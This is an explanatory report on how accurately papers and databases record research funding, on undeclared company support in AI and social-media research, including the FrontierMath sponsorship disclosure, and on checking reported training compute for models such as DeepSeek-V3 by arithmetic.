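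One of the papers shows how Web of Science can record extra funders. It stated that the study "was not funded", but listed as possible conflicts of interest the organisations that had funded the database it used and the drug companies that had funded unrelated work in the authors' department. Web of Science recorded all of them as funders. But some of the other "extra" funders may have been real, since Grassano and colleagues left out any organisation whose support was not clearly financial.

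They also looked for funding that authors had not mentioned at all. They took a sample of the papers that named no funder, set aside case reports, which rarely need a grant, and emailed the other papers' authors. Of the 77 who replied, about 13 said that someone other than their employer had contributed money. Scaled up, this means roughly 3% of all the papers had outside funding but mentioned none of it. That is 5% to 6% of the papers with outside funding, a much lower rate of omission than the checks that started from grants would suggest.

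The two kinds of result are compatible because Grassano and colleagues asked only whether authors had left out *every* funder, and papers that named any funder listed 3.3 on average. An author who credits Cancer Research UK but forgets a smaller charity would pass their test, but a check against the smaller charity's list of work it funded would catch the omission. The estimate also depends on very few people, and authors who had broken a funder's rules may have been less likely to reply.

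Scopus, the database behind the 57.3% figure, also contains errors. *Is Research Funding Always Beneficial?* (2022), a study of British research, checked by hand up to 100 articles of each funding type in six fields. In all six, most of the articles that Scopus data classed as university-funded had an outside funder.

Web of Science also has large gaps in the funding data it collects. *Funding acknowledgment analysis* (Tang, Hu and Liu, 2016) found funding details for 47% of the 2009–2014 papers in the database's main science index, but for only 0.16% of those that appeared solely in its social science and humanities indexes. Within the science index, 49% of English-language papers had funding details, compared with 34 out of 78,616 German-language papers. This difference reflects the database's collection policy rather than a lack of grants to German scientists, so counts of funders by country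 would have been misleading.

### Matching the names

Even when a database has copied an acknowledgement correctly, someone has to work out which organisation each name refers to. Grassano and colleagues note that the "German Research Foundation" and the "Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft" are the same body. For *Linking Global Science Funding to Research Publications*, Dalsgaard, Silva and Ai (2026) extracted 7.4 million different funder names from Web of Science and tried to match each one to an entry in a register of organisations.

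They first converted the names to lower case and grouped those with almost identical spelling. They then searched the register for an exact match, then a known alternative name, a partial match and finally an abbreviation. They checked the most common unmatched names by hand and processed the moderately common ones with software that recognises organisation names. They tried using large language models to judge the matches, but in these early experiments the models tended to confuse organisations or give wrong answers confidently.

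The method found at least one possible match for 1.9 million names, which are about a quarter of the different names but account for 72% of all funder mentions in papers. It matched nearly every name that occurred more than 1,000 times but left 73.5% of the rarest names unmatched, so small charities and little-known companies are the most likely to be missed.

Some abbreviations fit more than one organisation. For these, the researchers offer an optional rule that chooses the candidate in the first author's country and, if there is none, tries the countries of the last, second and third authors in turn. The rule is sensible, but if the grant belonged to a third author in another country, and the first author's country has a funder with the same initials, it will wrongly choose the funder in the first author's country.

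Dalsgaard and colleagues then read the acknowledgements in 250 papers and compared them with the matched data. They did the same with 100 papers each for OpenAlex, a free index of research, and Dimensions, a commercial one.

| | Recall | Precision | Papers with every funder found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Science, with matched names | 0.73 | 0.96 | 54% |
| OpenAlex | 0.64 | 0.95 | 42% |
| Dimensions | 0.60 | 0.86 | 48% |

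The recall of 0.73 is the share of individual funders identified, so it isn't comparable with the 92.8% that Grassano and colleagues found for Web of Science, which is the share of papers with any funder listed. The newer data does better on that measure, with at least one correct funder for 98% of papers. Much of the shortfall in recall may come from the name matching, since 28% of funder mentions had no match and 27% of funders were missing from the checked papers.

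Both studies treat the paper's text as correct, so neither measures whether authors reported their funders accurately. Estimating how many papers a funder actually paid for requires accounting for both the funders that authors leave out and the named funders that the database misses. If authors name 80% of their funders and the database captures 73% of those, the overall recall is 0.80 × 0.73, or about 58%. This assumes that the database is no worse at finding the funders that authors tend to forget. In practice, small funders may be more likely to be missed at both stages.

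### How misattribution happens

Most of the known causes of inaccurate funding statements are mundane, and few require anyone to lie. A common one is that the money was not given for a specific paper. Research groups often pay their staff from several grants at once, and a paper may draw on equipment from one, a student from another and an idea developed on a third. *Research Funding in the Middle East and North Africa* (2023) includes a small survey in which authors explained the funding they had acknowledged. Only 10 of the 28 who replied made clear that it was dedicated to the research in the paper. Some of the others described salaries from their employers for research in general.

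Papers with many authors make this worse, because one person usually writes the acknowledgement for everyone. *Is Research Funding Always Beneficial?* found many articles whose authors each had different funders, which suggests that nobody had funded the study itself. In the acknowledgements of *Characterization, description, and considerations for the use of funding acknowledgement data*, Paul-Hus, Desrochers and Costas (2016) thank a Dutch research centre and a South African one in a sentence about Costas's stay in Montreal as a visiting scholar, and two Canadian funders for supporting the study. A database that simply lists all four as funders would not show that only the Canadian ones were thanked for supporting the study. Panova, Matveeva and Sterligov linked funders to individual authors instead of whole papers, for scientists in post-Soviet countries, and got markedly different results.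 For example, a paper with one Kazakh author and nine German ones may credit a German agency that never gave the Kazakh author anything.

Funders' rules can also encourage authors to credit funders too readily. NSF requires an acknowledgement in any publication "based on or developed under" a project it supports, according to Nevada EPSCoR's *NSF Acknowledgement and Disclaimer 2026* (2026), a notice to researchers on one such grant. The notice provides a standard sentence to copy, with a "supported in part by" version for partial support. Researchers who have to report results at the end of a grant have a reason to add its number to any remotely related paper. Tang and colleagues mention earlier warnings about "ghost and gift" funders, meaning those that paid for work but are not acknowledged and those that are credited for work they did not support. Scholars borrowed the terms from disputes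 over authorship.

Other funders don't say clearly how they want to be acknowledged, so authors choose their own wording. Bordons, Morillo and Álvarez-Bornstein (2024), in *Towards higher standardization of funding acknowledgements in scientific publications*, found that this makes it harder to link fellowships to the papers they led to. Some authors don't name their funder in the acknowledgements at all. OpenAlex noted that some researchers listed the Hakai Institute in Canada as their affiliation instead, so a search of acknowledgements would miss their papers.

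Indirect support is harder to classify, and it matters most for computing. Dalsgaard and colleagues acknowledge a Danish foundation, an NSF grant and time on a computing system at Indiana University. The computing time came through a national programme that NSF supports with five further grants, and they correctly followed convention by citing all five grant numbers. As a result, a search for any of those grants would return their paper about funder names, although the grants paid for a shared computing service and the researchers used a small part of it. The acknowledgement could look identical in a paper on training a language model that used far more of the service.

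National laboratories raise the same problem. Leiden Madtrics' *Acknowledging the Difficulties*, a blog post from Leiden University's research-metrics group, compares how four databases recorded one paper's acknowledgement. The acknowledgement named the American Heart Association, the US Department of Energy and Argonne National Laboratory, which the department funds. The post describes the association's support as the most direct, the department's as financial but less direct, and the laboratory's as logistical. Web of Science and Scopus recorded a grant number only for the department, while Dimensions and Crossref recorded one only for the association.

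Publishers can introduce the final errors when they pass on funding details or fail to. An earlier version of the Dutch study, de Jonge and Kramer's *The Availability and completeness of funder metadata in Crossref*, found that 25% of 2021 articles had any funder details in Crossref. It also warned that this figure is hard to judge, since nobody knows how many of the articles had funding to report. In October 2025 the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, issued guidance on formatting funding statements. De Jonge, Rieck and Ancion (2025), who all work for national funders, complained in *Open funder metadata is essential for true research transparency* that the guidance overlooked the need to release the same information as open data. Anyone counting 100,000 papers depends on the data publishers deposit, although a well-formatted statement does help someone reading a single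 paper.

### Correcting a count

If the precision and recall of a set of funding data are known, a researcher can estimate the true share of papers that a funder supported:

true share = observed share × precision ÷ recall

Suppose a database credits a company with funding 100 of 1,000 papers, an observed share of 10%. If the database's precision is 0.95, 95 of those credits are correct. If its recall is 0.5, those 95 papers are half of the ones the company funded, so the full number is 190. The true share is 10% × 0.95 ÷ 0.5, or 19%.

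The table gives the corrected share for an observed 10% under other assumptions.

| Recall | Precision 0.95 | Precision 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10.6% | 8.3% |
| 0.7 | 13.6% | 10.7% |
| 0.5 | 19.0% | 15.0% |
| 0.3 | 31.7% | 25.0% |

When recall is low, a small error in estimating it changes the answer a lot. This is a problem because recall is harder to measure than precision.

In the cancer study, MEDLINE marked 22.8% of the papers as funded. Multiplying that by the precision (0.957) and dividing by the recall (0.419) gives 52.1%, the share that Grassano and colleagues found by hand. The two results had to match because they had measured precision and recall on the same papers. The correction is risky when the precision and recall come from elsewhere.

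Precision (the share of credits that are correct) in one field is a particularly poor guide to precision in another. Suppose a database finds half of a company's papers and wrongly credits the company with 1 in 200 of everyone else's. If the company funded 19% of the papers in a field, about 96% of the credits are correct. If it funded only 1%, precision drops to about 50%, even though the database's error rates are the same.

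The numbers also have to refer to the same thing. According to the National Science Board's *Using funding acknowledgments to track federally funded research over time* (2023), 53% of recent astronomy and astrophysics papers acknowledged US federal funding. Multiplying that by Stahlman's 71.4% would be a mistake even if every survey answer were right, because an astronomer who didn't tick NSF may have ticked NASA. NASA is also a federal agency, so the acknowledgement would still be correct.

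Funding trends need a separate correction for each period. If a funder supports a steady 20% of papers while recall improves from 0.4 to 0.6, its observed share rises from 8% to 12%, even if no paper credits it falsely. Its share would appear to grow by half when only the reporting had changed. This could realistically happen, since Mijatović and colleagues found that reporting improved between 2014 and 2020.

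### What carries over to AI papers

None of these studies measured accuracy in AI papers. The closest evidence comes from Wu (2022), *An Analysis of Acknowledgments in NLP Conference Proceedings*, which extracted 7,838 acknowledgements from papers at two leading conferences on language processing between 2005 and 2021. In the last few of those years, about 79% of papers had an acknowledgements section. China's main science foundation appeared 2,408 times and NSF 1,653 times. Wu did not compare these acknowledgements with funders' records, so the figures show only what papers reported and still need correcting.

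The general findings probably hold reasonably well for university AI researchers with public grants. They work under the same NSF and EU rules as astronomers and biologists, and make the same kinds of mistake. The shortest acknowledgement Wu found, "This work was supported by the NIH," credits a funder but would have failed the test that Mijatović and colleagues used because it has no grant number.

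Company support, such as a gift or a batch of cloud credits, may have no grant number and no entry in a public register, so nobody can run the same test on it. Wu found 224 acknowledgements of Nvidia, often for gifts of GPUs.

Many AI papers are also written by employees of the company that funded the work. Acknowledgements often omit the employer. When Grassano and colleagues emailed researchers whose cancer papers named no funder, at least half said their employer had supported the work. In a company's AI paper, the listed affiliations may be the only sign of the funding. Of the 30 earlier studies that Grassano and colleagues reviewed, 22 counted only acknowledgements, a method that would treat such a paper as having no funder. Counting affiliations as well would fix most of this, but it would still miss company money that academics don't disclose.

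The databases may also cover AI less well. The Web of Science funding data that Tang and colleagues examined came almost entirely from science journals, while much AI research appears at conferences or in technical reports that companies post online. A count based on journals could miss a company's papers even if those papers list every funder.

To measure recall for company support, someone would need to check papers against a company's own list of the researchers it gave money, chips or cloud credits to. The studies of public funding used lists like that. The recall of 0.5 in the worked example is an assumption, and the evidence from cancer research and astronomy does not show whether the real figure for company support in AI is higher or lower.

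## How much company support goes undeclared in research on AI and technology?

Studies of company support for AI research start from what authors declare in their papers. By that measure, companies funded about one in ten papers at leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. The true share is probably higher, but nobody has measured by how much. The best evidence on undeclared support comes from research on social media, where 49% of papers had company ties that could be found in public data, but only 20% disclosed a tie in print.

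### Company funding at AI conferences

In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) used Scopus to look up the funders of 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences. Scopus takes its funding details mainly from acknowledgements.

| Funders listed in Scopus | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one company | 4,801 | 9.6% |
| Only public or non-profit funders | 25,190 | 50.6% |
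| None | 19,820 | 39.8% |

To identify the companies, they extracted 78,333 funder names from these papers and from others linked to them by citations. One person reviewed the roughly 4,200 most common names and marked 382 as companies. Merging variants such as "Amazon" and "AWS" reduced these to 216. Software then searched the rarer names for close matches to the 216 and found 2,754 more. A startup that funded three papers would therefore go uncounted unless its name resembled one of the 216.

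Gnewuch and Ruas treat their figure as a lower bound, mainly because authors sometimes omit a funder. Employers account for a larger gap, because authors rarely thank them in acknowledgements. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, counted affiliations instead of acknowledgements in 58,687 papers on language processing, and found that 27.65% had at least one author from a company. The shares were 32% at ACL and 35% at EMNLP, the two language conferences that Gnewuch and Ruas also used. Gnewuch and Ruas classed only 11% of language-processing papers as company-funded. The two studies cover different periods, however, and an affiliation doesn't prove that the company funded the work, especially since only 2.68% of the papers Bosten and Kleinberg studied were written entirely by company authors.

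The dataset also has no papers from NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, because the version of Scopus that Gnewuch and Ruas used did not include it. They replaced it with another conference, ICML. Leaving out NeurIPS reduces the number of company-funded papers they could find, but it lowers the percentage only if NeurIPS papers name companies more often than ICML papers do.

An older study did include NeurIPS. In *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, Hagendorff and Meding (2020) searched 10,772 papers presented at NeurIPS, ICML and CVPR, a computer vision conference, between 2015 and 2019. Among papers whose authors listed only academic affiliations, 15% to 20% mentioned a company in the acknowledgements. That is well above 10%, even though this excludes papers with a declared company author. They may have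 found more partly because they searched the papers themselves instead of relying on a database. But they also counted any mention of a company, so a paper thanking a Google employee for comments could have counted the same as one thanking Google for a grant.

Wrongly matched or wrongly listed funders push the other way, so the 9.6% is very likely too low but isn't a strict minimum.

The trend in the company-funded share is harder to interpret than its level. The share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that companies were moving away from conferences and releasing reports on their own websites. A change in how authors or Scopus recorded funding could also have caused some of this movement.

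### Correcting the 10%

The correction from the previous section (observed share × precision ÷ recall) gives an idea of how much higher the true share might be. Nobody has measured precision or recall for company funding in AI papers, so both values have to come from elsewhere. The table assumes a precision of 0.95, similar to that of the better databases of public funding.

| Assumed recall | Basis for the assumption | Corrected share |
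|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | Authors name companies as often as Australian researchers named their medical research council, and Scopus loses nothing | 12% |
| 0.55 | The same authors, but the database finds only 73% of the funders they name | 17% |
| 0.50 | A search of acknowledgements finds half of the supported papers | 18% |

The last assumption comes from *Enabling Discoveries* (2020), a review of an NSF programme for new technologies and instruments. The reviewers believed their automated search had found only about half of the papers the programme supported, mostly because authors had left out the award or acknowledged it incompletely. They checked several dozen of the papers the search found, and none was a false match.

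All three assumptions are based on public grants, and recall for company gifts could easily be worse. If recall were 0.3, the corrected share would be about 30%, so the range of 12% to 18% is an illustration, not an estimate. The range also leaves out most of the research that companies fund through salaries.

### Undeclared ties in social media research

Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, looked for company support outside the papers themselves. They collected 295 articles about social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They then searched the public database OpenAlex and the companies' own announcements of grants and fellowships for links between each of the 1,210 authors and Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn. They checked every funding and employment link by hand against a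 separate source.

A paper had a "disclosable tie" if at least one author had received funding from one of the four companies, worked for one, or collaborated with its employees within a certain period before publication. The period followed each journal's rules on competing interests: three years for *Nature*, four for *PNAS* and five for *Science*.

They found disclosable ties for 49% of the papers. Only 20% showed a tie in the published article, whether in the authors' affiliations, the competing-interests statement or the acknowledgements. If the public data were complete, the articles would have revealed a tie for about 41% of the papers that had one. Of the 227 papers that explicitly declared no competing interests, 42% (about 95) had a disclosable tie. These made up roughly two thirds of all the papers with ties.

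A tie covers much more than funding for the paper itself. Suppose a psychologist wrote a paper on memory with a Google researcher in 2021, then published a study of Facebook in *Nature* in 2023. The second paper would have a disclosable tie, even though Google did not fund it and it concerns a competitor's product. Past collaboration was the most common tie, ahead of funding, and employment was relatively rare. The 49% therefore does not mean companies funded half of this research.

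The 42% also doesn't mean that all those authors made false statements, since some may have honestly believed that an old joint paper wasn't a competing interest. But this can't explain every omission, because the mix of collaboration, funding and employment was similar in papers that declared a tie and papers that didn't. If authors had left out only past collaborations, the undeclared ties would have included far less funding.

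The public data were also very incomplete. The team compared the CVs of academics who had served as editors for these papers with the public sources it had used for the authors. Those sources showed only 14% of the years in which an editor had received company funding. Because there were few editors, the plausible range is wide, from 5% to 25%. Most of the missing years involved Meta (61%) or Google (32%). CVs are self-reports too, but academics have a good reason to list grants on them, since grants help them get jobs and promotions. They may have less reason to mention the money in a paper about the company that gave it.

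This check suggests that the 49% is too low, but the true figure can't be seven times higher because it would exceed 100%. When the team added up each author's years of funding and collaboration across the four companies, the top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the total, so many of the missing years probably belong to people whose papers already counted as tied.

Outsiders can't repeat the count because the team did not release its data, saying it could not hide the identities of the people in it. But the team's own declaration is unusually detailed. It states that Google and Meta paid for accommodation at two conferences, that one author was named on a $50,000 Meta grant but received no money from it, and that two authors belong to a research centre that received funding and cloud credits from Microsoft. Under a looser reading of the rules, the team could have left out most of these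 details.

### How far the result carries to AI

Meta, Google and Microsoft are also major AI developers and fund academics in both AI and social media research, so undeclared ties probably extend beyond social media research. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, describe the norms for disclosing company funding as lenient across technology research, including AI. That paper is an argument by many of the same researchers, so it adds little independent evidence.

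Disclosure rules are weaker in AI than at the journals in the social media study. Bosten and Kleinberg note that the ACL, the association behind many language-processing conferences, did not require conflict-of-interest statements. Hagendorff and Meding found explicit conflict statements in only three of the 10,772 papers they examined. They searched for particular phrases and may have missed other wordings, but this hardly matters with a count so low. An AI author who doesn't mention a company grant may therefore have broken no conference rule, while a *Nature* author who wrongly declares no competing interests has made a false statement.

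However, AI researchers often list a company as their affiliation, so readers can see many of the ties without a declaration. In the social media sample, by contrast, only 8% of papers had a company employee among the authors. Undeclared support in AI research may consist mostly of grants, gifts and consulting for university researchers, but no study has measured it.

The 14% from the CV check should not be used to correct the figure for AI papers, which it would raise from 9.6% to about 65%. It is the share of funded years in editors' careers that left a public trace, whereas the correction needs the share of funded papers that named the company. These shares can differ because an academic with a five-year gift from Meta might write 30 papers in that time and use the money for three of them.

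Several researchers have proposed stricter rules. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023), which had to use authors' affiliations as a stand-in for funding, calls for authors to list every source of funding and for the ACL's online archive to label papers as publicly funded, privately funded or both. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) describes options that range from requiring disclosure to refusing papers whose authors have certain financial interests. Such rules would make omissions easier to punish, but detecting them would still require an outside record.

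### FrontierMath

A paper can leave out a company's support even when the people who wrote it know who paid, as the case of FrontierMath shows. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group that also publishes widely used estimates of training compute, created it with the help of more than 60 mathematicians. The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot. OpenAI then commissioned 300 problems, which it owns.

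According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI's contract with OpenAI required it to get permission before publicly disclosing the company's involvement. Epoch AI asked for permission before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but did not receive it until shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model on 20 December. The first four versions of the FrontierMath paper therefore did not mention OpenAI. The fifth, posted on the day of the o3 presentation, acknowledged OpenAI's support in creating the benchmark.

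OpenAI announced that o3 had solved just over 25% of the problems, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. Readers could learn from the new acknowledgement that OpenAI had supported the test, but not that it owned the problems and had access to most of the solutions. Epoch AI did not explain this until January 2025, after one of its contractors complained online that the contributing mathematicians had not been told.

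Many contributors had not known about OpenAI's role. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologized and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. But Epoch AI's own statement shows that the contract did not stop it from telling contributors that *an* AI company was paying. The contract explains why the paper did not name OpenAI, but not why Epoch AI failed to tell all the contributors that it had a commercial sponsor.

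Besiroglu also said that Epoch AI had a verbal agreement with OpenAI not to train models on the problems, and that OpenAI had no access to a separate set kept for independent tests. Epoch AI was still developing that set, so the correction was itself slightly inaccurate at first. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed OpenAI's score but that Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested o3 on the new set, The Decoder reported. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained on the problems, but outsiders cannot check a verbal agreement.

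A researcher counting OpenAI-funded papers in early December 2024 would have missed this one, however carefully they read the acknowledgements. OpenAI's contract with Epoch AI and its payment records would have revealed the support, but neither was public.

Epoch AI has since changed its practice. It promised to tell contributors about company funding and data access before they take part and to disclose both publicly. Its results page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. It also states that xAI paid for an evaluation of its Grok 4 model and provided compute credits, and that Epoch AI signed no confidentiality agreement and kept editorial control.

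Epoch AI's *Funders* now lists work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, with a short description of each project. It gives amounts for most large donations but not for the company contracts, and it may omit engagements worth less than $30,000. It therefore shows that OpenAI was a client in both 2024/25 and 2026, but not what share of Epoch AI's income came from OpenAI. The list is self-reported, although Epoch AI's clients could contradict it if it were wrong.

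### Credits, chips and access to models

Much company support for AI research is not money. A company can give researchers cloud credits, donate chips, or let them use its models for free or before release. Gnewuch and Ruas did not try to measure this support, although they call it a major channel of influence. Some of it may be in their data anyway, because Scopus may list a company as a funder when authors thank it for hardware.

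*Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), a study of how scientists use large AI models, lists in its funding statement money from Microsoft and two charitable funders, research credits from OpenAI, and computing time from two supercomputing centres. Only one item, a foundation grant, has a number. The statement is more complete than most, but it doesn't give the value of OpenAI's credits.

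Such support is hard to value even with full records. At the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own training, 100,000 GPU-hours would be worth $200,000. A cloud company might value the same hours at its higher list price, though providing them could cost it much less if the chips would otherwise have been idle. Early access to a model may have no price. A dollar amount also would not show that the researchers needed the company's permission to do the work, which may matter more for judging their independence.

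Financial records can be clearer when a donor gives money for computing instead of the computing itself. Epoch AI's list includes $600,000 from the funder Coefficient Giving in July 2026, marked as a compute budget. If a company had donated the same computing as credits, a search for grants might have missed it.

### Supercomputer time

Public supercomputing centres should be easier to check than companies, because they record who received computing time and how much they used. They also have reason to want accurate acknowledgements. NCSA, at the University of Illinois, tells users of its Delta system that proper acknowledgement is critical to winning further funding.

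No published study appears to have compared a computing centre's allocation records with the acknowledgements in AI papers. The closest is a check by Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov (2025) in *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing*, which covers research in all fields. They searched acknowledgements for words such as "supercomputer" and "HPC" (high-performance computing) to count papers based on work that used a supercomputer. To find out how many papers this search missed, they obtained lists of registered users from the University of Strasbourg's computing centre and from HPC4AI, a facility at the University of Turin.

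They matched the users to their publications, downloaded the full texts they could get, and had a language model look for clear statements that the authors had used a supercomputer. They then checked by hand the papers that the search of acknowledgements had missed.

| | Strasbourg | Turin |
|---|---|---|
| Registered users | 1,405 | 111 |
| Users matched to publications | 843 | 66 |
| Full texts examined | 1,859 | 261 |
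| Papers that stated supercomputer use | 195 | 21 |
| Of these, found through acknowledgements | 137 (70%) | 13 (62%) |

The Turin figure comes from so few papers that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. In the papers that the search missed, the authors had mentioned the supercomputer in the methods or results, so searching only the acknowledgements can make honest reporting look like an omission.

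The check can't reveal use that authors never mentioned. Bianchini and colleagues used the lists only to choose whose papers to read, and did not know which papers had relied on the machines. If authors had used the supercomputer for 50 more Strasbourg papers without mentioning it, the 70% would not have changed. The researchers also excluded cloud computing, which is how companies often provide support.

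In the main dataset, about 1% of AI papers in 2024 acknowledged a supercomputer. Dividing by the recall of 62% to 70% raises this to around 1.5%, assuming that AI authors place their acknowledgements the same way other authors do. This share is small, but the dataset includes any paper with terms such as "image processing" or "neural network", and most of those papers need little computing. The share does not show how often large AI projects fail to mention donated computing time.

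*Comparing the Consumption of CPU Hours with Scientific Output* (Knepper and Börner, 2016) had better usage records but a weaker list of papers. Knepper and Börner studied XSEDE, an NSF-funded network of American supercomputers, using records of 5.4 billion processor-hours from 2011 to 2015. The system generated these records when users logged in and ran jobs, so they were much more reliable than anyone's memory. The publications came from a database that users filled in themselves. Of its 2,882 entries, 222 described preliminary work done before the project received any computing time. After further cleaning, 1,641 remained. Knepper and Börner used the data to map which institutions and fields used the most computing time. They did not check whether the papers acknowledged XSEDE, and AI was not their subject.

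A proper comparison looks feasible for at least some centres. NERSC, a US Department of Energy computing centre, asks users to include their award number in the acknowledgements. With the centre's cooperation, a researcher could take every award for an AI project, find the resulting papers and count how many cite the number. They would need to read each paper in full, because at Strasbourg 30% of the statements were outside the acknowledgements. They would also need to ask the project leaders about papers that mentioned no supercomputer.

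## Can a reported compute figure be checked by arithmetic?

Arithmetic can partly check a reported compute figure. If a developer publishes a model's size, training tokens and GPU-hours, anyone can estimate the training compute in two ways and see whether the results agree. This can expose impossible figures and very large mistakes, but it can't confirm that the training run happened as described.

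### Two estimates of the same number

One estimate starts from the design of the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are the ones the model uses for any one token. The other estimate starts from the chips:

training compute = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation

The 3,600 converts hours to seconds. Peak speed is the number of operations per second that a chip could perform if it never had to wait, and it depends on how precisely the chip stores each number. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, reports that chips can typically do twice as many operations per second when they use 8 bits per number instead of 16. Using the peak speed for the wrong one of these formats would therefore typically double or halve the compute estimate.

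Utilisation is usually the only quantity in the second formula that outsiders don't know. They can set the two estimates equal and solve for it:

utilisation = (6 × active parameters × tokens) ÷ (GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak speed)

A result above 100% is impossible, so at least one of the reported figures must be wrong. A result far below the normal range suggests an error or an inefficient training run. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of models, gives 30% to 50% as typical for large runs, while Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60%.

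### Where the 6 comes from and when it fails

To process a token, a model multiplies each active parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total. This calculation, called the forward pass, takes two operations per parameter. During training, a backward pass then works out how to change the parameters to improve the prediction. It takes about twice as many operations, because the computer has to trace the error back through the model's layers and also calculate how much each parameter contributed to it. Training therefore takes about six operations per active parameter for each token.

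For sparse models, the formula greatly overestimates compute if someone uses the total parameter count instead of the number activated per token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion per token. Using the total would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 18 times too high and above the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. The correct count puts the model at about a third of the threshold.

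Long texts cause a smaller error. Language models use a mechanism called attention to relate each token to the ones before it. The formula leaves out the compute used for attention, which grows with the length of the text. For Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, Erben and colleagues found that the formula falls only about 6% short of a detailed count. They warn that the formula would become unreliable if developers trained mainly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens.

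In small models, lookup tables can cause more error in the formula's estimate than attention does, because they contain many parameters but need almost no arithmetic. Epoch AI counted the operations in the original transformer, a 2017 translation model, layer by layer and got about 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. The formula gives 9.6 × 10^18, over a third more, mainly because about 62 million of the model's 213 million parameters are in lookup tables.

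The formula is least useful for reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers to problems and training rewards the good ones. Generating those answers takes extra forward passes. The developer may also discard some answers or train on others several times. To estimate the compute, an outsider needs to know the number and length of the answers, and developers seldom publish either. Utilisation is also harder to guess, because a model writes its answers one token at a time but can read a whole training text at once.

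### DeepSeek-V3

For V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens, the first formula gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek reported 2.664 million GPU-hours of pretraining, which equals 9.6 billion chip-seconds. The company did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. In a January 2025 newsletter, Epoch AI assumed that each of DeepSeek's H800 chips could perform 1.5 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second. At that speed, the chips could have performed 1.4 × 10^25 operations in the reported time, and the training used about 23% of that capacity. Utilisation was about 35% when measured against the chips' 16-bit peak of about 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second.

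The table shows what the utilisation would have been if DeepSeek had reported a different number of hours for the same model and tokens.

| Reported GPU-hours | Utilisation at Epoch AI's 8-bit peak | Utilisation at the 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 122% (impossible) | 185% (impossible) |
| 0.61 million | 100% | 151% (impossible) |
| 1.2 million | 51% | 77% |
| 2.664 million (actual report) | 23% | 35% |
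| 5.3 million | 11% | 17% |

At Epoch AI's assumed peak, any figure below 0.61 million hours would be impossible. DeepSeek's figure is more than four times that minimum.

Epoch AI found no evidence that DeepSeek had underreported its compute, and thought the reported hours were, if anything, high for a model of this design. It attributed the low utilisation to the time spent moving data between chips. V3 divides most of its parameters into groups called experts, which are on different chips, and sends each token to only a few of them, so the chips must constantly exchange data. Epoch AI estimated that one of the several transfers needed for each token would add up to about 11 days over the whole run if it all went over the cluster's slower network. DeepSeek had to hide much of this delay by doing calculations while the data moved.

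DeepSeek later published figures that allow a better check. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, May 2025) compared two ways of wiring the company's 2,048 chips together. The cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day with the wiring DeepSeek had chosen. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens would take 54.3 days and 2.667 million GPU-hours, almost exactly the 2.664 million in the original report.

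Zhao and colleagues gave the utilisation as 38.9% of the 16-bit peak, compared with the 35% that an outsider would calculate. The difference arises because they included attention, which raised the count for texts of 4,096 tokens from 222 billion operations per token (6 × 37 billion) to 250 billion. They also gave a figure of 43.7%, which includes attention operations that some software counts even though the model doesn't use their results. The compute for the same training run is therefore 3.3, 3.7 or 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, depending on which operations one counts. None of these figures is dishonest, but a reader comparing two models could mistake a difference in counting for a difference in compute.

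The paper also casts doubt on Epoch AI's assumption of a slower version of the H800. The paper's speed and utilisation figures imply a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second, and doubling that gives an 8-bit peak of nearly 2 × 10^15. With the faster chip, V3's 8-bit utilisation falls to about 17% and the minimum possible time to 0.46 million hours. The test for impossible figures therefore also depends on knowing exactly which chip the developer used.

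All of this evidence is self-reported by DeepSeek. But it would have been harder to invent than a single total, because the speeds, operation counts and utilisation in a paper about network wiring all had to match a report from five months earlier.

### Comparing V3 with Llama

Comparison with a conventional model helps explain V3's low GPU-hours. Willison points out in the blog post *deepseek v3* that Meta used 30.84 million GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, 11 times V3's total, on a similar number of tokens. Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, which is also about 11 times as many as V3 activates. Meta's stated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP implies a utilisation of about 35% of the 16-bit peak, the same as V3's.

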